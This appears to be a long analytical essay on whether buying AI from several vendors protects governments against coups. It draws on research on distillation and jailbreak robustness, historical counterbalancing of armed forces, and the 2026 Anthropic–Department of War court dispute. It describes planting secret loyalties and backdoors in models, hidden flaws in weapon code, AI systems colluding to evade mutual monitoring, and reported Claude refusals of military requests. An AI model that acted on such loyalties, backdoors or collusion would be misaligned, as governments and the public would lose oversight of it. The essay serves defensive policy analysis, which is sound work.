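Systemic robustness divided by the number of models fell from 0.54 to 0.29 in the pool of six and from 0.68 to 0.48 in the pool of eight. Most of the decline came in the second round for the pool of six and in the first for the pool of eight, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

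Even before distillation, an attacker needed far fewer attacks than there were models. Five of the six models in the smaller pool belonged to the Qwen family, while the eight models in the larger pool came from five developers. This may help explain why the larger pool was more robust for its size, although the pools also differed in other ways.

The effect on an attacker who wanted to compromise only half the models depended on the pool. In the pool of six, the number of attacks needed barely changed after the first round and was 17 per cent lower after the second, while the number needed to compromise all six fell by 47 per cent. In the pool of eight, the number needed to compromise half was 31 per cent lower after both rounds, about the same as the fall for all eight.

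Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to the products that institutions buy. The models were open, meaning anyone can download them, and the attackers had full access to their internal workings. Customers of a hosted model don't have that access, and the provider may add filters that catch some attacks. The six models in the smaller pool also started without any safety training, unlike most commercial products.

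The counts are also estimates, because finding the true minimum would take too much computing. The researchers used a search that can overstate the number of attacks needed but not understate it, so a more skilful attacker might need fewer.

Besides making the models more alike, distillation may have weakened each one. In another test, on ten smaller language models, average individual robustness fell by 5.3 per cent, while the systemic measure for 85 per cent of the pool fell by 15 per cent. The researchers compared each pool with itself before distillation. Comparing it with models given the same amount of training from several teachers would show more clearly how much of the decline comes from having one teacher.

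Persuading a model to answer a harmful request is also different from taking control of a model that handles a ministry's letters, which an attacker might attempt by hiding an instruction in a document for the model to follow. The two attacks might exploit some of the same weaknesses, but the experiment did not test this.

The measure counts models rather than the institutions that use them. If nine out of ten ministries use one model and the tenth uses another, a single attack may reach nine of them even if the two models have no weakness in common. To use the measure, a government would have to count each model once for every ministry that relies on it and know what each attack costs.

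### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Distillation could also spread a trait that someone had deliberately put into the teacher model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest. The student still acquired the trait, though a person reading the numbers would have seen no sign of it. Harmful dispositions could pass to a student in the same way.

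The researchers observed this only when teacher and student had the same base model, the general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular uses. This is an argument for vendor diversity, provided that the vendors' models have different bases. A trait hidden in the outputs of a Qwen-based teacher could pass to other models built on the same version of Qwen, but would probably not pass to a Llama-based model.

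Using different base models protects only against traits hidden in unrelated data. If the teacher's answers openly show a bias or a bad habit, a student with any base model can learn it. The pools that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested became easier to compromise even though their models did not all have the same base.

None of these experiments involved a planted secret loyalty, so they don't show whether one would survive distillation. Some evidence suggests that planted behaviour can survive other kinds of training. Ghanem cites a preprint by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model that had learned to insert exploitable flaws into code under certain conditions kept doing so after safety training. A vendor that adapts another developer's base model therefore can't assume that its own safety training will remove whatever that developer, or an intruder, planted.

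A ministry would have to know each model's base model and teacher models to judge whether two providers' models are likely to share a planted trait. That information is often unavailable. Kim and colleagues could not consistently find out even the basic architecture of the commercial models they studied.

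## How rulers use separate forces to prevent coups

Many rulers divide armed power among several forces so that nobody can take over all of it at once, which is much the same reason a government might divide its purchases among vendors. These rulers fear a coup, an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the ruler. Edward Luttwak, whose 1969 handbook shaped much of the later thinking about coups, described the method as infiltrating a small but critical part of the state and using it to cut the government off from the rest. A plotter may need only a few units near the capital if everyone else then accepts the result.

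Counterbalancing is meant to ensure that those few units are not enough for a coup. The ruler creates a second armed force, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police or a militia, with its own recruits, commanders and weapons. It answers to the ruler or to the interior ministry, so the army's generals can't order it to stand aside. The political scientist Erica De Bruin said in an interview with Hamilton College, where she teaches, that this independence from the military chain of command is crucial, and that the force also needs access to the places plotters try to seize.

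### What the second force needs

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) is the classic description of the practice, based on Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Arab states had 55 coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad, who seized power there in 1970, was still president when Quinlivan wrote.

Quinlivan found the same five practices in all three countries. Rulers gave sensitive posts to people tied to them by family, tribe or religion. They built a parallel military and set up several security agencies to watch the army and one another. They gave regular officers good technical training and found the money to pay for everything.

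Quinlivan argues that training the officers makes coups less likely. A skilled officer knows how much force it takes to defeat a guard unit and will want a comfortable margin. He therefore has to bring more units into the plot and plan in more detail, which gives the security agencies more to discover.

The parallel military has to be large, loyal and close enough to fight disloyal units around the regime's critical points, but it doesn't have to match the army in size or be able to win a civil war. Quinlivan thinks it needs the same kinds of weapons as army units, because otherwise plotters will ignore it. Its own soldiers must also believe they can stand up to the army.

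The Saudi National Guard meets these conditions. It recruits from tribes of the central Nejd region that stood by the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, during a revolt in 1929. The regular army recruits heavily from the Hejaz, a western region that Ibn Saud conquered. In the 1970s the government decided to base the army in new military cities near the frontiers and the Guard around Riyadh, Jeddah and Ha'il, which put the Guard between the army and the capital. By the late 1990s the Guard had eight brigades, three of them mechanised, while the army had eight armoured and mechanised brigades and some smaller units.

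A second force can itself become a threat. In Syria, Asad's brother Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, which Asad had created to protect the regime and which became the largest force in Damascus. When Asad fell ill in 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to replace him. He brought in the Special Forces, the Republican Guard and part of an armoured division, and the two sides faced each other for more than a month in early 1984 before Rifaat backed down. Asad survived because he had more than one counterweight. Iraq's rulers had learned the danger of relying on a single security agency in 1973, when its head came close to overthrowing them.

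### Two explanations of why it might work

One explanation is that separate forces make a plot harder to organise. Every commander the plotters approach might report them. If each has a one in ten chance of doing so, a plot that needs three commanders has a 73 per cent chance of staying secret (0.9³), but one that needs eight has only a 43 per cent chance. Officers of a single army see one another constantly, whereas the commanders of separate forces have few ordinary reasons to meet, so their meetings attract attention.

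The other explanation is that members of the second force have a reason to resist. If a coup succeeds, the new rulers will probably disband the second force, because the old ruler could use it to fight his way back. The plotters can promise to keep it, but once in power they would have a strong reason to break that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Resistance matters partly because it affects whether other soldiers expect the coup to succeed. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others are likely to do. Most soldiers want to avoid ending up on the losing side and fighting their comrades. Few will oppose a coup they expect to succeed, which makes it likely to succeed, and few will join one they expect to fail. Plotters therefore try to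 make success look certain, for example by seizing a broadcasting station and announcing that they already hold power. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin's book extends this approach. She observes that plotters who can coordinate extensively in advance may not have to move any troops.

An invented example shows how a guard changes the contest. Suppose an army officer loses 10 points by ending up on the losing side and nothing by ending up on the winning side. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, joining costs 10(1 − p) on average and resisting costs 10p, so the officer should join whenever p is above 50 per cent. A guard officer faces the same penalties but also expects to lose 6 points if the coup succeeds with the guard's help, because the new rulers will disband the unit anyway:

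cost of joining = 6p + 10(1 − p)

cost of resisting = 10p

The guard officer should join only if p is above 71 per cent. If army officers know this, they will think the coup less likely to succeed, and some who would have joined will stay in barracks.

If separate forces work by making it harder for plotters to coordinate, rulers who have them should face fewer coup attempts. If they work by resisting coups, the main effect should be that more attempts fail.

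### What De Bruin found

Many earlier studies, including Quinlivan's, looked at rulers who had counterbalanced and stayed in power. Such cases can show how the practice works, but not how often it fails or whether the rulers would have survived without it. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin explains how she tried to avoid this problem in her 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*. She used more than 2,200 sources, including documents, memoirs and media stories, to compile data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. For each force she recorded who supervised it, who served in it, what weapons it had and where it was stationed, so she could leave out forces that had no prospect of stopping the army.

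De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the military with separate forces, but found no sign that these rulers faced fewer attempts. The odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force.

De Bruin closely studied twelve failed and four successful coup attempts to find out why attempts fail, including those against Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, King Hassan II in Morocco and Manuel Noriega in Panama. Resistance, or the threat of it, explained the outcomes much more often than difficulty in coordinating did. This agrees with the statistics, which did not show the drop in attempts that barriers to coordination should have caused.

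However, studying only attempts biases the results toward the resistance explanation. A plot that collapses because two commanders never dare to talk to each other doesn't become an attempt, so it can't be among the sixteen. The statistics on attempts partly answer this objection, but only if nothing else about rulers with separate forces raised the number of attempts.

Albrecht and Eibl (2018) put more emphasis on coordination, describing counterbalancing as a way to make it harder for plotters to work together. Using data from the Middle East and North Africa, they argue that the best defence depends on who is plotting, because senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different motives and opportunities. A general may need other commanders to cooperate, while a colonel who already leads troops near the palace may need less help.

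For the ruler, the two findings pull in opposite directions:

chance of overthrow = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

A ruler might reasonably hesitate to create a guard that would eventually make him safer, because creating it could provoke a coup attempt before the guard is ready. Suppose, hypothetically, that he faces a 4 per cent chance of an attempt each year and that half of all attempts succeed, which is close to the historical average. His annual chance of overthrow is then 2 per cent. An established guard that reduced the success rate to 30 per cent would lower that chance to 1.2 per cent. But if creating the guard first raised the chance of an attempt to 6 per cent, while it had too few trained soldiers to resist, his chance of overthrow that year would be 3 per cent.

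### Why a new force can provoke a coup

Officers may see a new force as their replacement. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, enlarged his presidential guard and asked parliament to authorise a popular militia. The militia was officially meant to help Rhodesia gain independence, but it would also have been separate from the army and able to oppose it. Rumours spread that he planned to enlarge the guard again. The Page 99 Test's *Erica De Bruin's How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) quotes De Bruin's account, in which officers took the plans as evidence that he wanted to replace them. They overthrew him in February 1966.

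De Bruin compared Ghana with three other countries whose rulers created new forces in the 1960s and early 1970s. Modibo Keita of Mali built up a popular militia and was overthrown in 1968. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police forces and stayed in power. The pattern was similar in her wider data, where new popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect.

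A militarised police force has an obvious job besides watching the army, which may make it less alarming to army officers. But dividing the data by type of force leaves fewer cases in each group, so a real effect could easily go undetected. Ghana's army officers also resented the country's guard, among other things, even though guards as a group appeared harmless.

Timing may matter as much as the type of force. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage to divide their forces when the army may retaliate, and looks to the aftermath of failed coups for part of the explanation. A ruler who has just defeated a plot may be freer to divide the forces because the officers most likely to object are in prison, in exile or under suspicion.

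### Whether the forces cause the results

De Bruin believes that creating a second force provokes coup attempts, but she acknowledges that her data can't rule out another explanation. Rulers who fear a coup are the most likely to create a second force, and they are also the most likely to face a coup whether or not they create one. The reaction of Ghana's officers to Nkrumah's plans supports her view, but evidence from one country can't settle the question for 110 countries.

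If rulers at risk of a coup have more separate forces than safe ones, a simple comparison could hide a real reduction in coup attempts. A comparison could also overstate the effect of counterbalancing, because rulers who create a guard often purge disloyal officers, promote relatives and pay their commanders well at the same time, and those measures may explain some of the failed coups. De Bruin checked whether the strength of the army could explain her results and found that it was only weakly related to either counterbalancing or coup success.

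Counting forces alone can also mislead. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, points out that India has many separate security forces but little risk of a coup. India divides its forces by task, because fighting insurgents requires different training and equipment from deterring Pakistan. A study that treats these forces as counterweights will wrongly attribute India's low coup risk to them.

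Studies may disagree partly because they use different measures. According to a later study of how to measure these practices, also called *Coup-proofing*, Powell found in 2012 that paramilitary forces reduced both coup attempts and their success, while the number of effective ground forces affected neither. Böhmelt and Pilster found that coups became less likely up to the point of two equally strong forces, and more likely again beyond it. Jerg Gutmann, of the University of Hamburg, says his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He wishes De Bruin had shown how her results for coup success change with other measures of counterbalancing.

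*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of hanging. The success rate then depends on how much risk plotters will accept, and is a poor guide to how hard the regime is to overthrow. A ruler who made coups harder would face fewer attempts, but about the same share of them would succeed.

De Bruin found the opposite pattern. The two accounts are compatible if officers who expect to lose their positions will attempt a coup at worse odds. More attempts would then fail partly because the plotters were desperate, and the guard would deserve less credit. Unlike success rates, her case studies can show whether a guard actually fought. They are good evidence that resistance has defeated particular coups, but the statistics are weaker evidence of how much safer a second force makes the average ruler.

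### Coups that turn into civil wars

When a guard resists a coup, two armed forces may fight in the capital. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight makes this more likely. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, one in 1963 that ended without bloodshed and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war. A guard that saves a ruler from a coup can therefore start a deadly war, even when the coup itself would have been bloodless.

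Separate forces may also make rebellion more likely in countries where no coup has taken place. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, studied 49 African states from 1970 to 2000. He counted the ground forces in each state that could plausibly stop a coup and estimated the chance that an armed conflict with at least 25 battle deaths would begin in a given year. The last column below extends his annual figures to ten years, assuming the risk stays constant.

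| Effective ground forces | Chance of a new conflict in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.1% | 10% |
| Two | 1.8% | 17% |
| Three | 3.2% | 28% |
| Four | 5.9% | 46% |

These estimates are imprecise. Each extra force multiplied the odds of conflict by about 1.7, but the margin of error runs from almost no increase to nearly a tripling. The result was statistically significant under some of Powell's methods and narrowly missed significance under others. Some of the conflicts he counted were bloody coups, although he adjusted for coup attempts in the same year. Causation may also run the other way, because a government that expects a rebellion has reason to create new forces to fight it.

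Powell (2017) later narrowed the argument in *Leader Survival Strategies*. He expects separate forces to make civil war more likely mainly when the ruler is too afraid of a coup to send his best troops away from the capital. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire had a presidential division that was better trained and equipped than the regular army, but he refused to use it during the invasions of Shaba province or the First Congo War.

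### Weaker armies

Measures that stop officers from plotting together also stop them from fighting well as a group. Muammar Gaddafi frequently moved or purged Libya's commanders and barred the regular army from forming division-level commands. Officers therefore had to improvise these commands during the war with Chad in the 1980s, and Libya lost badly despite having far more advanced weapons. In Zaire, the air force accidentally bombed the government's own soldiers.

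The second force also takes money and good soldiers from the first. Stevens gave his paramilitary police modern weapons and Cuban advisers, and eventually disarmed Sierra Leone's regular army. Sékou Touré of Guinea built up a militia while appointing illiterate soldiers as army officers. A badly led army may also be less loyal in a crisis. Dworschak describes research that found soldiers were more likely to join an uprising where rulers had counterbalanced, although one of the studies found the risk was lowest when they did so moderately. His own results suggest that dividing forces by task, as in India, makes soldiers less likely to change sides.

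The evidence from wars between states is similar. Pilster and Böhmelt, whose work Powell cites, examined wars from 1965 to 1999 and found that more heavily coup-proofed armies suffered higher casualty rates than their opponents. De Bruin credits Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* with helping to show that coup-proofing can weaken armies on the battlefield. Coup-proofing also includes purges, political promotions and limits on training, so separate forces may account for only part of the damage.

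Rulers may accept this damage knowingly. Nouri al-Maliki, prime minister of Iraq, divided and politicised his security forces, and many people blamed him for their poor performance against the Islamic State. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes Article on Coup Prevention in Iraq* summarises her argument that his choices were still rational, because a coup endangers a ruler personally much more than a weak army does.

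But a weak army can eventually endanger the ruler too. By 2012 Mali had an army of 7,300 and a separate paramilitary force of 4,800, led by a presidential guard known as the Red Berets. The country had gone two decades without a coup, but it was losing ground to rebels, and soldiers complained openly about how President Touré was running the war. They overthrew him that March. The Red Berets soon attempted a counter-coup but failed.

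Saddam Hussein's Iraq shows how hard it is to have a guard that is both loyal and strong. At the start of the war with Iran in 1980, his Republican Guard was a single large brigade, recruited increasingly from his home town of Tikrit. Fearing defeat in 1987, he expanded it to 28 brigades, and it became the army's main attacking force. Tikrit could not supply that many soldiers, so the Guard took in college students and capable officers from many communities. After losing the Gulf War in 1991, Saddam created a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the ordinary one.

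No coup ever removed him. A foreign invasion did so in 2003, and rebels drove Hafez al-Asad's son from power in Syria in 2024.

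## Applying the logic of separate forces to software and AI suppliers

Rulers divide their armies because coups have so far required soldiers. If AI systems replaced a large part of an army, someone who secretly controlled those systems could seize power without persuading any officers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. They recommend, among other measures, that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

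They mean systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

### How a provider's models could acquire a secret loyalty

Forethought thinks a senior executive of a leading AI company is the person most likely to plant a secret loyalty, although a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also do it. In its scenario, a chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions. He tells them to train the next generation of models to serve him while appearing to serve everyone else. Those models help build their successors and pass the loyalty on. Eventually the company sells a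 model to the army, or a defence contractor uses one to design weapons, and the weapons acquire the loyalty too.

Testing a model at purchase may be too late, because the systems that built it could already have done extensive work to ensure it would pass.

In 2025 a secret loyalty would have been very difficult to plant. Colleagues would probably have noticed the large amount of technical work required, and the deception that researchers had trained into models was easy to discover. If the work were automated, there would be no colleagues to notice it, and more capable models could hide a loyalty better. Methods of detection should also improve, so it isn't certain that hiding a loyalty will be easier than finding one. But auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its models. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which auditors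 looked for a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not.

If an army has only one AI provider, a secret loyalty or security flaw in that provider's models could affect every AI system the army uses. With several providers of similar ability, the government could also use their systems to monitor one another. Forethought warns that several contractors are not enough if they all use one developer's AI to design their products. They might all do so because a contractor that used a weaker model could not compete.

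Forethought matches most of its proposed rules to particular routes to a coup, and it lists the rule about providers only as a protection against secret loyalties. That rule would not help against a president who openly demanded that every provider build systems to obey him. For that danger, Forethought recommends dividing command so that no one person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

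### Four premises

To say that a plotter has captured a provider means here that the plotter has secretly gained control of its models. The case for several providers then needs four premises, which Forethought does not list in this form:

1. A plotter cannot capture all the providers.
2. Institutions that use an uncaptured provider will notice the coup in time.
3. They will be willing to resist it.
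4. They will be able to resist it.

Buying from several vendors secures only the first premise directly, but De Bruin found that separate forces defeat coups mainly because they are willing to resist.

Even the first premise is uncertain. A loyalty planted by one company's chief executive should stay in that company's models, unless another company has trained its own models on their outputs. But an intelligence service could try to break into every company, and models from different providers share some weaknesses. A government with several contracts may also depend mainly on one provider. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, an army can choose among several AI advisers, but most of its personnel use the same one because it is the best.

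Forethought points out that a secretly loyal model could design many weapons with the same hidden flaw, which a plotter could later use to hack them. The plotter might then not need to put a loyalty into the weapons themselves. This approach might suit a plotter better if inspectors examined the weapons more carefully than they examined the model.

Plotters often win a coup by convincing everyone else that they have already won, and other institutions may learn the truth too late. In the scenario with several AI advisers, the plotters hack the most popular one, and it tells all its users that the coup has broad military support and can't be reversed. An institution that used a different adviser might learn that this was false, but only if that adviser had its own sources of information. Two advisers that rely on the same false reports may both conclude that the coup has succeeded.

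Willingness to resist is harder to obtain. The officers of a presidential guard resist partly because the new rulers would probably disband their unit, but an AI system has no career to lose. Its response would depend on its training and on the people who give it orders. Military AI in 2025 followed instructions and left legal judgments to human operators. Forethought wants fully autonomous systems to refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal.

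A coup may succeed even if most AI systems refuse to join it. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that a plotter might succeed with 10 per cent of the systems if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A cautious developer might well train its systems to do nothing, because a system that acted on its own reading of the constitution could start a war by mistake.

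AI systems could be more dependable than guards in one respect. Soldiers tend to support the side they expect to win, whereas a developer could train a system to defend the lawful government whatever its chances of winning. But the system would have to identify the lawful government, and the courts, the legislature and the president may disagree about which one that is in a crisis.

Quinlivan thought that a parallel force needed the same kinds of weapons as the army to resist a coup. Most police forces don't have them, whoever supplies their software. An oversight body can't fight, but it can warn the public and refuse to authorise spending, which may make a coup look less certain to succeed. Forethought cites examples from De Bruin's book of how small a successful coup force can be: about 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten in Ghana in 1981.

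### An army, a police force and an oversight body

A hypothetical example shows how the choice of providers affects the risk. A country's army, police force and oversight body all depend on AI, and there are three providers. Each provider has a 10 per cent chance of having been captured by a plotter, independently of the others. An institution falls if the plotter gains control of it through its AI.

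| Arrangement | Chance that all three institutions fall | Chance that the army falls |
|---|---|---|
| One provider supplies all three institutions | 10% | 10% |
| Each institution has its own provider | 0.1% | 10% |
| Each institution uses all three providers, and any one can compromise it | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Each institution uses all three providers, and acts only when at least two agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

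If each institution uses a different provider, the plotter compromises all three institutions only by capturing every provider, which has probability 0.1³. If an institution uses all three providers and any one of them can compromise it, the probability of compromise is 1 − 0.9³, because the institution is safe only when all three providers are safe. If the institution follows a majority vote of the three, the plotter must capture at least two, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³.

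The last three arrangements use the same three providers, but the chance of losing all the institutions ranges from 0.1 to 27.1 per cent. How the providers are allocated therefore matters as much as how many there are. The worst arrangement is nearly three times as risky as using a single provider.

A government could create that worst arrangement by accident. An army might buy its planning, communications and weapons control systems from three different providers, any one of which could give a plotter control of the whole force. This could happen even if the army followed Forethought's rule that several providers should help design and develop military AI. If three providers' models each wrote a third of a weapon's code, one secretly loyal model could hide a backdoor in its third. The protection comes from having the models check one another's work, which is closer to the mutual monitoring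 that Forethought describes elsewhere.

Giving each institution its own provider leaves the army's risk at 10 per cent. If a plotter can take power with the army alone, this arrangement is no safer than one provider for everything.

Dividing the army's robots equally among the three providers would help only if the uncaptured robots resisted. Someone who captured one provider would control a third of the robots. That would probably be enough if the rest did nothing, and the chance of capturing at least one provider is 27.1 per cent. If the rest fought back, the plotter would probably need at least two providers, and the chance of that is 2.8 per cent. The risk is therefore almost ten times higher if the other robots do nothing, even though the government has bought the same products in both cases.

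Majority voting protects the army best, but it requires running three models for every important decision. Something also has to count the votes, and a plotter who controlled the counting would not need to capture any provider. A plotter who captured two providers could use their models to block lawful orders as well as approve unlawful ones.

These figures assume that the providers are compromised independently. If a tenth of each provider's risk came from events that captured all three (a beta factor of 0.1), the chance of losing all three institutions would rise from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent with a different provider for each institution. With majority voting, it would rise only from 2.8 to about 3.3 per cent. On the other hand, the calculation also assumes a single plotter. If three chief executives each captured their own company's models, the institutions would fall to three rivals,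 who might well oppose one another.

### Whether models from different providers would cooperate

Some AI safety researchers think the greater danger is that AI systems will cooperate without any human plotter. Suppose a government relies on 20 systems, all far more intelligent than people, to watch one another. If they can all achieve more of their goals by cooperating than by exposing one another, it may be naive to expect them not to cooperate. They might not need to communicate, because each could predict that the others would reason the same way. In that case, buying the systems from different companies would do little to prevent them from cooperating.

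One reply is that collusion between AI systems depends on conditions that designers can change. It is easiest when the systems are few, similar and free to communicate, and when the plan works even if some of them don't join in. A government can use systems with different training and opposing jobs, such as one that proposes plans and another that looks for faults in them, and can restrict communication between the systems. It can also restart a system from a saved state many times, changing what it is told, to see when it behaves deceptively. Copies of the same model need particular care, and in some arrangements a government would have to count them as one source of advice.

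Critics of this reply doubt that governments could control these conditions well enough. Providers train their models on much of the same text, so the models have much of their knowledge in common. Many systems also work over the internet, where communication is hard to restrict. The reply shows at most that some arrangements could prevent collusion, and governments might still prefer cheaper arrangements that don't. Neither side has proof, and experience with present systems may not carry over to much more intelligent ones.

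### When a supplier refuses an order

Software security usually treats the vendor as a possible source of attack and the customer as the party to protect. But when the customer is a government, it can be the dangerous party, because a head of state can stage a coup by removing the legal limits on his own power. A provider could help protect the country by refusing to let the government use its models for something unlawful, but a government with several providers can take the same instruction to another one.

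Suppose each provider has a 70 per cent chance of refusing a particular unlawful order, independently of the others. A government with one provider has a 30 per cent chance that it will comply. A government with three has a 65.7 per cent chance that at least one will comply (1 − 0.7³). Requiring two of the three to accept the order would cut the government's chance to 21.6 per cent, but the government that gives the order may also be able to abolish the requirement.

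Competition may also make each provider less likely to refuse. A provider that refuses will lose business, and if it expects a competitor to accept, it will have little reason to think refusing will prevent anything.

Forethought's proposals include both buying from several providers and putting limits on government use into providers' contracts. The first can weaken the second, because a government can stop using one provider and buy from another with looser terms. Forethought argues that a government can't change such terms unilaterally, but that only protects the terms of each individual contract.

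### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government tried to do this to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that federal contracting had involved Claude since 2024, and that Anthropic won its first direct contract with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) in 2025. Anthropic's terms for military and intelligence customers ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

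Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through a later court opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The department was also negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. According to Mondaq, he said the department might otherwise label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act and designate the company essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

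The next day, President Trump used social media to order all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with it.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days.

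Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the department held that it must be free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose, and would not let private vendors dictate how.

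The department also doubted that Claude would work when commanders needed it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion column sympathetic to the department, says Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Anthropic developed Claude Gov, a version that could handle more of this work, but kept its two restrictions. A later disagreement over a sensitive military operation overseas increased the department's concern.

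The department asked for permission to do what the law allowed, and Anthropic wanted limits that were stricter than the law. No one had shown that the dispute involved an unlawful order, but it still shows what a government can do to a supplier that refuses a request.

The department had other suppliers. In 2025 it had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Within hours of the posts on 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this agreement also contained safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the replacement may have come with conditions.

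Claude was difficult to remove from the Defense Department's work. Hegseth called Anthropic a danger to national security but said that the company would keep serving the department for up to six months. Claude was in systems run by the department and its contractors, so replacing it involved many organisations. The government also continued to discuss using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

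Lock-in, which usually harms the customer, can thus make a refusal harder to get around. A government that needs six months to replace a model can't use a competitor's for an operation planned for next week. This protection is weaker if the government already has several models installed.

### The court proceedings

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. It filed the first in a federal district court in California on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims.

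Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's position, and had given the company no warning or chance to respond. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*, she also held that the law in question was aimed at sabotage and malicious code, not at a vendor's conduct in negotiations. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. But Lin's ruling left the department free to choose its AI vendor and did not require anyone to keep using Claude.

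The government had argued that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models and that the company might keep hidden access to them, a concern close to the fear of a secret loyalty. Lin found that Anthropic had no such access to models deployed in national security systems, and MeriTalk quotes her as saying that its technology was "no riskier" than any other "black box" AI model. She also noted that the government had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a threat.

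If Lin was right that the models are equally risky, replacing one provider with another does not remove the danger of a secret loyalty. The department would have to inspect every provider's models, or arrange them so that no single provider could do much harm. A secret loyalty is possible even without direct access, because a provider could train one into a model before delivering it.

The second case went to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit), which ruled for the government two to one on 25 September. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk. According to PJ Media, this case concerned a broader law covering anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of a technology. It was enough that Anthropic's restrictions might stop the software from performing a lawful mission,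 even if the company had no malicious intentions. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, because it thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract terms, not for what the company said in public. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines and former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan.

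MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* summarises a brief by the former officials. They said that Hegseth announced the decision before finding reasons for it. They also warned that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation. If they are right, the ruling makes other providers less likely to refuse an order, including an unlawful one.

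A think tank aligned with Trump took the department's side, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers advanced AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

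The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling concerned a different law, so the D.C. Circuit's earlier decision did not overturn it.

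### Whether private firms should limit military policy

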